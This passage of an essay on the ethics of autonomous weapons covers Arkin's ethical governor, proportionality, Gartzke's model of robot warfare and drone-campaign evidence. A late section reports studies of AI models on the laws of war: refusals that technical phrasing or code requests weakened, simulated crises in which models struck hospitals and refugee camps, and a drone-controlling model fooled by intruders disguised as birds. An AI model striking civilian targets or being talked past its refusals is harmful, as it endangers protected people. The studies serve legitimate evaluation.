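The philosopher Bradley Strawser takes a more favourable view of robots because of what commanders owe their soldiers. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose them to potentially lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. If a robot can clear a minefield as well as an engineer can, it is wrong to send the engineer. Strawser applied the principle to remotely piloted drones, which he described as part of a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*,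 2014).

Simpson and Strawser may disagree less than they seem to. Simpson thinks civilians find it hard to trust a force that takes no risks. If he is right, the risk soldiers take on a foot patrol through a village serves the mission, so Strawser's principle permits it. A mission against an air-defence radar doesn't require civilians' trust, so sending a crew within the radar's range when a drone would do is a needless risk. How much shared danger helps a force win trust is an empirical question.

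Simpson also welcomes the burden of war because it helps to make war a last resort. Strawser's principle does not address this, because it concerns how a commander should pursue a goal that is already good. The worry that a lighter burden would make war easier to choose is realistic. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remote weapons are especially attractive to democratic leaders whose citizens do not want to die, or lose their children, for aims that may not be worth it.

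Strawser's principle gives little support to moral machines. It is about protecting soldiers from being killed, and a remotely piloted drone can often do that while a person still judges the targets. Strawser himself said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that autonomous drones scared him. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he said.

### Is the burden of conscience worth keeping?

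Riesen's essay on the Blog of the APA defends autonomous weapons out of concern for soldiers' minds as well as their lives. Riesen argues that a state should use a weapon that obeys the laws of war as reliably as the average drone crew, because fewer people would have to make life-and-death decisions and fewer would suffer psychological harm. Fewer would also carry guilt, which matters to Riesen because young adults bear much of the moral burden of their country's wars and being culpable is bad for a person.

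The German philosopher Günther Anders saw the same relief as a danger. Schwarz sets out his view, which dates from 1956, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. Anders called computers that take over people's decisions "electronic conscience automatons". People who use them can give up the burden of deciding and feel "both relieved and triumphant in equal parts". Anders thought people did this partly out of shame, because engineers can keep improving a machine while human beings stay much the same. He also thought the computer would do a different job from the one people gave it, because it can calculate only with what someone has turned into figures. The ruin of a country therefore counts as a loss to set against a profit.

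The political theorist Elke Schwarz agrees with Anders. She thinks that people who decide to kill must wrestle with their responsibility for it and tolerate the discomfort of a problem that has no clean solution, and that moral responsibility consists in doing this.

Coker is less one-sided in T.wai's *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that machines will probably do better than people in some narrowly defined situations, because they feel no fear and don't distort information to fit expectations. But a machine would make the same decision repeatedly, whereas a person balances one good against another and sometimes refuses to act against conscience.

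Riesen treats the burden of conscience as an injury, and Schwarz treats it as part of doing the job properly. Each is partly right. An operator's nightmares do nobody any good, and few people would object to a drug that stopped them without making the operator careless. But the reluctance that makes an operator ask for another look may save somebody's life. An army that removes the burden loses this reluctance along with the nightmares, unless engineers can build a substitute for it.

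Neither point shows that the work is valuable because a *person* does it. Showing that requires a case in which the result is just as good without a person, but something is still missing. Writing to the parents of a dead soldier is painful for a commander, and software could do it faster and perhaps in better prose. Most parents would still mind if they learned that software had written the letter, so some work loses part of its value when no person does it. Judging targets may be work of this kind, but the comparison is imperfect, because people in the path of a missile have a much stronger interest in a correct judgement than in a human one.

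The labour-saving argument is therefore weak against a machine that makes far fewer deadly mistakes than people do, but stronger against one that only matches people, which is all Riesen asks for. Riesen's case for such a machine rests mainly on the burden it lifts from soldiers, and critics think people who kill ought to carry at least part of that burden.

It is also doubtful that a machine could take over the burden. A machine without a conscience feels no guilt, so the guilt a soldier would have felt disappears. If the machine has a conscience, it would suffer in the soldier's place, and nothing would be saved if its suffering mattered as much as the soldier's. This is Simpson's dilemma with suffering in place of death.

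### The dispute over building moral machines

The dispute over autonomous weapons is part of a wider one about whether anyone should build moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that supporters usually give. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics until someone offers better reasons.

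Supporters say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making any moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the human operator to signs of a heart attack. Military software that recommends targets to an operator is similar, which suggests that armies can use a great deal of AI without building a moral machine.

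Another common reason for building moral machines is that they would do less harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that preventing harm is a matter of safety. Manufacturers make lawnmowers safer with guards and lift doors safer with sensors, and neither needs to reason about ethics. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it operates. Nobody can predict the next move of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but this is harmless because the program can only play Go.

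Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs only to be safe. But they argue that safety is not enough when a machine must choose between one person's safety and another's, when it could prevent harm by acting, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Their main example is a self-driving car that can't stop in time and must hit either one person or several. No human could take over quickly enough, so the car has to follow some rule about whom to spare. Confining such cars to special roads would keep them out of most dilemmas, but could lead to many avoidable deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers.

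This is a good reply for cars, but it does not apply as well to weapons. A car in a crash will hit somebody whatever it does, whereas a weapon can usually hold its fire. There are exceptions, such as a gun defending a ship against missiles, where holding fire may kill the crew. Restricting where a weapon operates also gives up less benefit if wider use would mainly have killed more people. The ICRC advises limiting an autonomous weapon's targets, area and time, the same remedy van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose for complex machines in general.

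Formosa and Ryan defend building some moral machines for some purposes, but it would be a mistake to cite their defence in favour of armed ones. They write that concerns about robots designed to kill people in war give reasons "to either ban outright or to think very carefully" before deploying them, and they list autonomous weapons among the cases where people may want to keep a human in the loop.

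The two sides also disagree about whether machines could be morally better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The objection is weaker in war, because states have agreed on laws of war, and engineers could design machines to follow them without settling what makes an act right or wrong. It still has some force for proportionality, because the law requires a judgement but provides no scale for making it.

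Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that handing moral reasoning to machines might be a mistake even if the machines were better at it. Aristotle thought that people need to practise moral judgement to live well, and many philosophers still agree. Formosa and Ryan find it "morally perverse" to turn down a better decision-maker just so that people can keep making worse decisions themselves. They seem right about decisions to kill, because a soldier's moral development is not worth a stranger's life. But this reply, too, works only if the machine actually makes better decisions.

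### A machine that only vetoes

Suppose a soldier chooses a target and pulls the trigger, and a computer in the rifle blocks the shot if it would be unlawful. The computer can never start an attack. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has designed a component for military robots that works similarly, checking each proposed attack against the laws of war.

The labour-saving argument largely does not apply to a machine veto fitted to the soldier's rifle. The soldier still has to judge every target and still bears responsibility for every shot, so the machine adds a second check without taking over any of the work.

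When the same computer is fitted to an autonomous weapon, it does take over the work of judging targets. The weapon picks a target and fires if the computer finds no reason to block the attack. No person has judged that target, so not blocking the attack amounts to approving it. Calling such a system "veto-only" is therefore misleading, and the labour-saving argument applies to it in full.

A veto can do harm even on a rifle. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. Similarly, a rifle might block a shot at a truck bomb because its software has misidentified the truck as an ambulance. Formosa and Ryan would say that a more capable machine could take the circumstances into account. That may be so, but a machine that weighs more circumstances also replaces more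 of the soldier's judgement. An override switch would be simpler, though soldiers could also use it to fire unlawful shots.

Soldiers might also start to rely on the veto. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 shots soldiers consider would be unlawful, and that careful soldiers recognise 90% of these and hold their fire. That leaves 5 unlawful shots. If the veto blocks 80% of those, only 1 gets through. But if soldiers become careless because they expect the machine to stop them, and recognise only 40%, they attempt 30 unlawful shots and 6 get through, compared with 5 when careful soldiers had no veto. With these invented numbers, adding the veto leads to more unlawful shots if soldiers come to recognise fewer than half of them themselves.

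An army could discourage such carelessness by investigating every blocked shot as a mistake by the soldier who attempted it. Soldiers would then have a reason to judge each target as if there were no veto, but the army would have more work than before it bought the machine.

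## Could a machine apply the laws of war better than a soldier?

Letting a machine decide whom to kill is much easier to defend if it would kill fewer people unlawfully than the soldier it replaces. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin is convinced that robots can meet that standard, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. No published field study compares machines and soldiers making the same decisions to attack, so the case for machines rests on evidence about soldiers' failings, designs that engineers have run in simulators, and tests of AI models with written questions and simulated conflicts.

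### Why a robot might do better

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may have a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and may die if they wait to be sure. A robot can wait, since the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier if the car exploded.

Engineers can also build robots without fear, anger or the wish for revenge. Arkin adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this partly explains why the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than people can. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their offences,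 and its presence alone might deter some.

The point about self-protection supports remote control as much as autonomy, because a distant operator can hold fire just as safely. It also depends on what the robot costs. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation…*, defends autonomous weapons but expects them to be very expensive. He argues that losing one could lead to deaths later, so an army might have good reason to let it shoot back. That reason would hardly apply to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

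The point about emotions is stronger, but it covers only some civilian deaths. Arkin lists causes of these deaths in war, including revenge, lust for power and genocidal hatred, and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. His list also includes accidents and the killing of civilians to help win the war. Machines have accidents too, and a robot would carry out a murderous strategy without the reluctance a soldier might feel.

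### The Army's survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. It contains these figures ("noncombatants" here are mostly civilians):

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
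| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating people.

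The survey relies on people's accounts of their own attitudes and behaviour, and Arkin does not say how many answered or how the Army chose them. "Mistreating" meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. The survey is therefore good evidence that many soldiers would not police one another, but it does not measure how often they attack unlawfully, which we would need to know to compare them with machines.

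Later writers have also made one survey result sound worse than it was. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare*, up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines "would not report" a comrade. Those figures include everyone who did not agree that they would, presumably including people who were unsure.

The link with anger supports Arkin's argument, since a robot doesn't get angry. But it is only a correlation, and the angriest soldiers may also have been in the worst places.

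### How the ethical governor works

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe an "ethical governor" that checks attacks between the part of a robot that proposes them and the part that fires. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. They argue that robots need such safeguards because people are moving "further downstream in the decision-making process".

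The governor starts work only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and only while there is a military need. It then goes through these steps:

1. *Evidence.* The robot's sensors classify the target, for example as a fighter or a civilian, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire. Otherwise the governor turns what it has received into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
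2. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares these statements with a list of forbidden attacks. Those that come from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two people's permission. Others come from the orders for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
3. *Obligations.* At least one order must positively require the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
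4. *Expected harm.* The governor takes the most effective weapon and tries each position from which it would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the damage from each of the others and keeps the lowest. If even that is too high for a target of this importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

If F₁, F₂ and so on are the prohibitions and O₁, O₂ and so on are the obligations, the middle two steps come to

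permitted = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …).

This is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter without a specific order to do so. But the strictness depends on how people write the orders. An order to "destroy all hostile vehicles in the zone" would remove most of that strictness.

When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to do the job. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take the target prisoner.

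A second component, the "ethical adaptor", acts after an attack. Arkin's Mobile Robot Lab describes it as "behavioral modification derived from moral emotions". The emotion is guilt, represented by a number that rises when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. When the number passes a set level, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons, and at a higher level it loses all of them. The number cannot fall during the mission.

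Arkin's team has run the governor in a simulator. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use it.

### An invented attack

Suppose a drone finds what looks like a rocket launcher in a village. Its software identifies it as one with 94% certainty, above the mission's 90% threshold. The launcher is inside the permitted zone, with no hospital or monument nearby, so no prohibition applies. The drone's orders are to destroy rocket launchers in this zone, so it is obligated to destroy this one.

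The drone carries a heavy missile and a light one. The governor estimates that the heavy missile would kill six civilians if fired from the north and four if fired from the east. Both numbers exceed the limit of two civilian deaths when the target is a rocket launcher, so the governor checks the light missile, which it estimates would kill three from the north and one from the east. The drone fires the light missile from the east.

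Every step worked as designed. But the governor relied on several things that it could not check:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the target is a launcher | 94% | Recognition software |
| Certainty required | 90% | Whoever set up the mission |
| Civilians likely to die | 1 | Sensors, maps and a model of the blast |
| Civilians who may die for a launcher | 2 | Whoever judged the launcher's importance |
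| Duty to attack launchers here | Yes | Whoever wrote the orders |

Suppose a family is sheltering in a cellar, and five people die instead of one. The adaptor raises the guilt number and takes away the light missile. This may prevent more deaths on the same mission, but it gives the drone no information about cellars, so another drone with the same map would make the same mistake.

The governor is therefore mainly a way to act consistently on facts and judgements that come from somewhere else. It could still be useful, because a computer can compare hundreds of firing positions better than a frightened soldier can, and the law requires attackers to take such precautions when they are feasible. But most of the hard parts of the soldier's job are in the table, among the facts and judgements that the governor has to be given.

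### Recognising civilians, surrender and the wounded

Arkin accepts this and lists distinguishing fighters from civilians as one of the "daunting problems remaining". MacIntosh finds it ironic that the skills people share with animals, such as noticing their surroundings, are the hardest to automate, while the "higher" functions of morality and law are easier.

Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because a person's legal status depends on what they are doing and why. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites the Red Cross's test for when a civilian has joined the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man carrying a crate towards a mortar may meet all three conditions if the crate holds shells and none if it holds bread. MacIntosh suggests that a weapon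 could use metal detectors to find out who is armed "and is therefore a genuine threat". That seems wrong, since a farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep.

Surrender and injury raise the same difficulty. The governor has a rule for both, but it works only if the sensors detect that someone has surrendered or can no longer fight. A fighter lying still in a ditch may be unconscious or waiting to shoot.

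When targets are rare, even a very accurate recogniser can be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a district contains 10 rocket launchers and 990 other vehicles, and the software flags 95% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles. It will flag about 9.5 launchers and 19.8 other vehicles, so only about one flagged vehicle in three is a launcher. The governor's certainty figure has to account for how rare launchers are in the district, and a figure worked out in a place with many launchers would be far too high here. Soldiers have the same problem, but they can often use clues that nobody thought to give the software.

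Arkin's best reply is that when the situation is unclear, a robot can wait, look again from another angle or move closer, because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. This is a good answer when only the robot is in danger, but a weaker one when waiting puts soldiers or civilians at risk.

An enemy can also exploit a rule of holding fire when in doubt. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, had AI models control simulated drones that defended an area against intruders, with birds and civilian drones in the same sky. Over five runs, a model close to the best available never lost a defender by colliding with something harmless, while each team using a cheaper model lost three to five. When the researchers disguised the intruders as birds, the stronger model gave up the chase in about 60% of its decisions. Adding a one-sentence warning about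 disguises to its instructions cut this to between 0% and 25%.

The experiment gave the models clear reference pictures rather than footage from a moving camera, so real conditions would be harder. Fighters who dress as civilians deceive soldiers in much the same way, and a soldier who has been warned about them may start shooting civilians. The experiment did not test whether the warning made the models more likely to attack real birds.

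### Can a program judge proportionality?

A program can easily produce a score that weighs an attack's military advantage against the risk to civilians. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human planner and an AI assistant assess an attack together, and such a score stays slightly positive during the first half hour.

It is hard to know whether the number is right. A simple formula would be score = A − w × c, where A is the military advantage, c is the expected number of civilian deaths and w is how much each death counts. If A is 10 and c is 4, raising w from 2 to 3 changes the score from 2 to −2, and the attack no longer goes ahead. The law does not specify w, so someone has to choose it, just as someone chose the limit of two civilians for a rocket launcher in the invented attack.

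Defenders of automation can reply that soldiers also give civilian harm some weight against military advantage, though they don't write it down, and that two officers may use very different weights. A written weight would have the real benefit of being consistent, and lawyers could examine it before anyone died. But the military advantage of a strike is hard to set beforehand, because destroying a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive and hardly at all by evening.

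In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) would leave the proportionality judgment to a commander, who decides where the weapon may operate. A commander might release an autonomous aircraft over a stretch of ocean where only enemy warships are likely to be, so the machine would not have to weigh harm to civilians. This works well at sea but would rarely work in a town, so it avoids the problem of computing proportionality more than it solves it.

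### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out a fully moral machine. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers new software for a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. A robot with the complete code must decide whether to release the engineer or keep her in custody. One choice is clearly right and the robot has all the information, but no program can make the right choice in every such case.

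The proof builds on the "halting problem", the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code, uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, it either stops or runs for ever. If D stops, H must have output yes, so D runs for ever. If D runs for ever, H must have output no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

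For any program P, someone could write railway switch software that runs P for as many steps as the software's input has characters. If P stops within that time, the software sends the train towards the workers. Some input will then cause a crash if, and only if, P eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

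Englert and colleagues describe a military scenario in which drones inspect the software of self-driving vehicles and destroy a convoy if its code is malicious. They conclude that lethal autonomous weapons will sometimes fail to identify the right action, and they would prefer that nobody developed any.

The proof is correct, but it gives little reason to prefer a soldier. Englert and colleagues make no claim about people. If a computer could in principle do everything a human brain does, the same limit applies to soldiers. If brains can do more, soldiers might escape the limit, but nobody has shown that a person can tell whether any given program will stop. In practice, a soldier checking a million lines of code would do much worse than a computer.

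The theorem also doesn't force the machine to kill anyone wrongly. A drone could test one input after another and attack only if it found one that made the software do harm. It would never destroy a convoy whose software was harmless, but it might still be testing when a convoy with malicious software crashed. No program can avoid both kinds of mistake in every case. Englert and colleagues grant that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and a weapon is far more likely to fail by mistaking a tractor for a tank.

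### Two defences of automating the rules

MacIntosh thinks the ideals behind the law support using robots. He argues that the rule of law is meant to let people live by impartial principles, but the people who enforce those principles are biased, tired and weak-willed. Robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". Each robot needs to do only its own part well, not master the whole of morality, just as a private has fewer decisions to make than a general.

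MacIntosh also questions the common demand that a person take a last look before a weapon strikes. The commander may have understood the situation best at the moment of launch, and may later become confused or give in to a temptation they had already decided to resist. A radio link that lets the commander recall a weapon might also let the enemy take it over.

MacIntosh makes an important exception, however, and accepts that there is reason to reconsider if many more people will die than the commander expected. Opponents of autonomous weapons want a human to take a last look mainly for such cases. MacIntosh replies that making the right decision matters more than who makes it, so a robot could reconsider if it could detect the change. But this again requires the perception that he says is hardest to automate. He also recognises that law is easier to automate if it consists of unambiguous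 rules whose application nobody disputes. A ban on attacking marked ambulances comes much closer to that than proportionality, which doesn't fit the description.

Müller's defence is more practical. The law already forbids weapons that cannot respect distinction and proportionality. Whether robots can respect them is a question for testing, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not. He wants binding technical standards, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute a robot that falls short of them. Robots that met the standards would not rape or act out of anger, and Müller expects them to reduce the overall suffering of war. He and Thomas Simpson, who doubts that robots can win civilians' trust, have recommended regulating these weapons instead of banning them.

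Müller qualifies his title with "probably", and he admits that long-run effects are very hard to predict and that telling whether an individual person is a fighter is "likely to be very difficult for some time". His argument is convincing for tanks, submarines and warships. For weapons that target individual people, it depends on machines being able to identify fighters, which he did not expect them to do soon.

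### How well do AI models apply the laws of war?

Arkin's governor uses rules that people write one at a time. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss situations nobody foresaw. Researchers have begun to test how well these models handle the laws of war.

Most models can answer questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. But the questions mostly test knowledge of the rules. In one, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers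 take feasible precautions. The models did not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as an attacker would.

Models also tend to refuse openly illegal requests. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models with 322 prompts, each asking for help breaking one of 161 rules of customary law. Most models rejected most of the prompts, but technical language and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained itself most often, giving reasons in 80% of cases, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). These results are encouraging for chatbots but are weaker evidence about weapons, because a model that refused every attack, lawful or not, would get a perfect score.

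Models do worse when they have to choose actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which a single model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose from 30 actions, including talks, strikes on military bases and strikes on hospitals or refugee camps. At least one country attacked a purely civilian target in 17% of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 67% of those with Llama 3.1. Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also became deadlier, from an average of 16.5 expected civilian deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

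Civilian strikes were less common than those percentages suggest. With three actions per country per turn, a run can contain 252 actions, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per run, or about one action in 70. That is still too often for a mistake like bombing a refugee camp, which the menu plainly labelled as such.

The most detailed test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often they complied with the applicable legal limits. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied 31% to 38.5% of the time. The most common violations were disproportionate force (38% of the total) and attacks on protected sites (27%).

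Models mostly broke the law because they failed to recognize that a rule applied, rather than because they recognized the rule and violated it anyway. Arkin's governor could fail in the same way, since a ban on attacks near hospitals has no effect if its input doesn't identify the building as a hospital.

The small models' poor results matter because the military case for letting a drone choose its target is strongest when the drone has no communications link and so cannot use a large model in a data centre. Compressing the small models to run faster cut their compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and they still took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to decide, exceeding the researchers' five-second limit for combat.

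The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the three AI models that marked the answers, using checklists by experts in military law, were also among the nine being tested. AI companies have since released more capable models, so the best would probably score higher today. But a written scenario supplies much of what a machine in combat would have to perceive for itself, for example that there is a hospital or that a crowd is unarmed.

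None of these tests gave soldiers the same tasks, so we can't tell whether an infantry officer would score above or below 92%. The Army's survey doesn't provide a comparison either, because it didn't test anyone's decisions. The survey and the tests do suggest that neither soldiers nor models reliably apply what they have been taught. Many soldiers in Iraq who had received ethical training still reported mistreating civilians or not knowing what to do, and some models bomb hospitals in simulations even though they can recite the rules of war almost perfectly.

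## What new problems might the saving create?

Machines could make war worse even if every attack they carried out were lawful. A government that risks no soldiers may fight more often, and civilians may doubt that it will stay. Its officers may get out of practice at moral judgement, and its weapons may trigger a response from an enemy's weapons before anyone can step in. Most of the evidence on these dangers comes from remotely piloted drones or from simulations, so it applies only indirectly to weapons that choose their own targets.

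### Gartzke's model of war without soldiers

In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) works out what might follow if machines replaced soldiers. He starts from a standard puzzle in the theory of war. Fighting destroys things both sides value, and most wars end in a settlement, so the two sides would do better to agree on the settlement without fighting. They sometimes fail to agree because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and its resolve (how much it is willing to suffer for what is at stake), and fighting then shows who was bluffing.

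An invented example shows how reducing one side's losses can lead to war. Two states, A and B, dispute 100 square kilometres. Each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning all of it in a war (they can't both be right), and each considers the harm it would suffer in the war as bad as giving up 20 square kilometres. Fighting is therefore worth 65 − 20 = 45 to each. Since 45 + 45 is less than 100, they can divide the land in a way that both prefer to war. Now A replaces its soldiers with robots, and the harm it expects falls from 20 to 5. Fighting is worth 60 to A and still 45 to B, a total of 105, so no division satisfies both and they fight.

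Gartzke's argument, which he makes in words and not equations, then runs as follows:

1. Fewer of the automated side's people die, so its government needs less political support to fight. It uses force more often and in more places, usually on a small scale.
2. The fighting reveals less about resolve, because a government that risks only machines hasn't shown that it would accept deaths. Wars therefore drag on.
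3. The opponent can't do much harm on the battlefield, since factories replace the robots it destroys.
4. The opponent either gives in or looks for people to hurt elsewhere, such as leaders, supply crews, allies and eventually civilians.

In the example, B could threaten A's cities with harm worth another 15, which would bring A's losses back to 20 and make a deal possible again. Gartzke's real-world example is Somalia, where the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to withdraw by inflicting 18 American casualties.

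If both sides have robots, the side whose robots lose can build more instead of surrendering. The winner then has to destroy factories or threaten people. Gartzke compares this to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States turned to bombers partly to avoid the slaughter of the trenches. Their crews could rarely hit military targets accurately, and the two countries ended up bombing cities.

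The model assumes that leaders weigh the costs of war, that lives matter far more to them than equipment, and that automation puts soldiers out of the enemy's reach. It also assumes that the weaker side can reach civilians and will gain by hurting them. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an attack on a city may make its people more determined. Gartzke accepts that some opponents will concede rather than attack civilians, so "peace will break out in some places".

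Gartzke writes mainly about remote control, which already keeps many operators safe. Letting the machine choose its own targets strengthens the effect mostly where drone pilots still have to work near the front, as in Ukraine.

### Evidence from drone campaigns

The longest test so far is the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Gartzke and Walsh (2022) found in *The drawbacks of drones* that strikes which killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities, without reducing attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism, which counts against the common view that drones create terrorists by killing bystanders. Gartzke and Walsh think the strikes drove militants into cities, where they didn't know the area and the government was stronger, so they attacked civilians instead.

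This fits the prediction that violence will move towards civilians, though the reason for the shift is somewhat different. The attacks took place in Pakistan's cities, not in the United States, which sent the drones. According to this account, the militants were adapting to a new place more than trying to make the war harder on Americans.

Other researchers found that the campaign reduced violence. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* reports that the area covered by the campaign had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before the strikes began. The campaign was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, partly because insurgents changed their behaviour in anticipation of strikes. Both findings could be true if some of the violence moved to the cities. *Do remotely piloted aerial vehicles make terrorism more costly for terrorists?*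 is harder to reconcile with Gartzke's model, because it covers 2008 to 2013 and finds that the strikes reduced terrorism overall.

Gartzke also expects rivals to skirmish with machines more or less continuously. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* reports that India and Pakistan now use drones constantly along the militarised line dividing Kashmir, and describes this force as cheap and deniable. But the two countries fought along that line long before they had drones, so this is only weak support for Gartzke's prediction.

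### Does the public back wars that cost no soldiers?

Fear of casualties restrains elected governments only if voters care how many soldiers die. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested whether drones weaken this restraint. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and gave each of them one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories differed in the forces used (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the purpose of the attack (fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings or saving a government from overthrow).

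People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for every purpose. The gap was fairly small, about the size of the gap between men and women, and Walsh and Schulzke expect it to matter mainly when the public is closely divided. They also expect autonomous drones to widen the gap only slightly, because the pilots of remotely controlled drones are already far from danger.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. A government might choose drones because a place is especially dangerous for troops, so people who read about drones may imagine a different war from people who read about soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which participants believed that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather. Support did not differ between the two.

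So safer weapons seem unlikely to cause much more war by changing public opinion. But leaders can also respond directly to the lower risk of casualties, without waiting for voters to change their minds. Gartzke and Walsh write that drones encourage the use of force in places where the risk of military casualties would otherwise outweigh the benefits. The surveys don't test that claim, since none of their participants were leaders deciding whether to use force.

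### Statman's case that drones make war more humane

The philosopher Daniel Statman sees drones and robots as moral progress. In *Drones and Robots*, he calls the arguments against fully autonomous weapons weak and compares drone campaigns favourably with the great battles of the past, which caused enormous casualties. He also thinks drones make it easier to aim defensive force at the people who are morally responsible for a threat.

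Statman's main point is that a state without drones would usually still fight, but with tanks, helicopters or bombers, which would kill more civilians. A few precise strikes may also persuade an enemy to back down before a full-scale war starts. A state that can act without risking its soldiers may be more willing to stop a genocide abroad, since it is hard to justify ordering people to die for strangers.

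He adds that an objection to drones should not also condemn weapons that nearly everyone except pacifists accepts, such as artillery and cruise missiles, whose operators are often far from danger too. This test works well against the complaint that killing from safety is unfair, but less well against Gartzke's worry about how easy attacks become. Someone can accept cruise missiles and still not want governments to be able to launch similar attacks every day.

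Statman and Gartzke disagree mostly about what would happen without drones. Suppose drones halve the number of civilians killed in each attack. Total civilian deaths fall by half if the number of attacks stays the same, but rise by 50% if governments attack three times as often. Statman is probably right about wars already under way, whereas Gartzke's argument concerns wars that would otherwise not have begun.

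The hope that unmanned weapons would encourage humanitarian interventions has mixed support. Walsh and Schulzke's participants were more willing to use drones than ground troops to stop mass killings, but no more willing to use drones than piloted aircraft, which many states already have.

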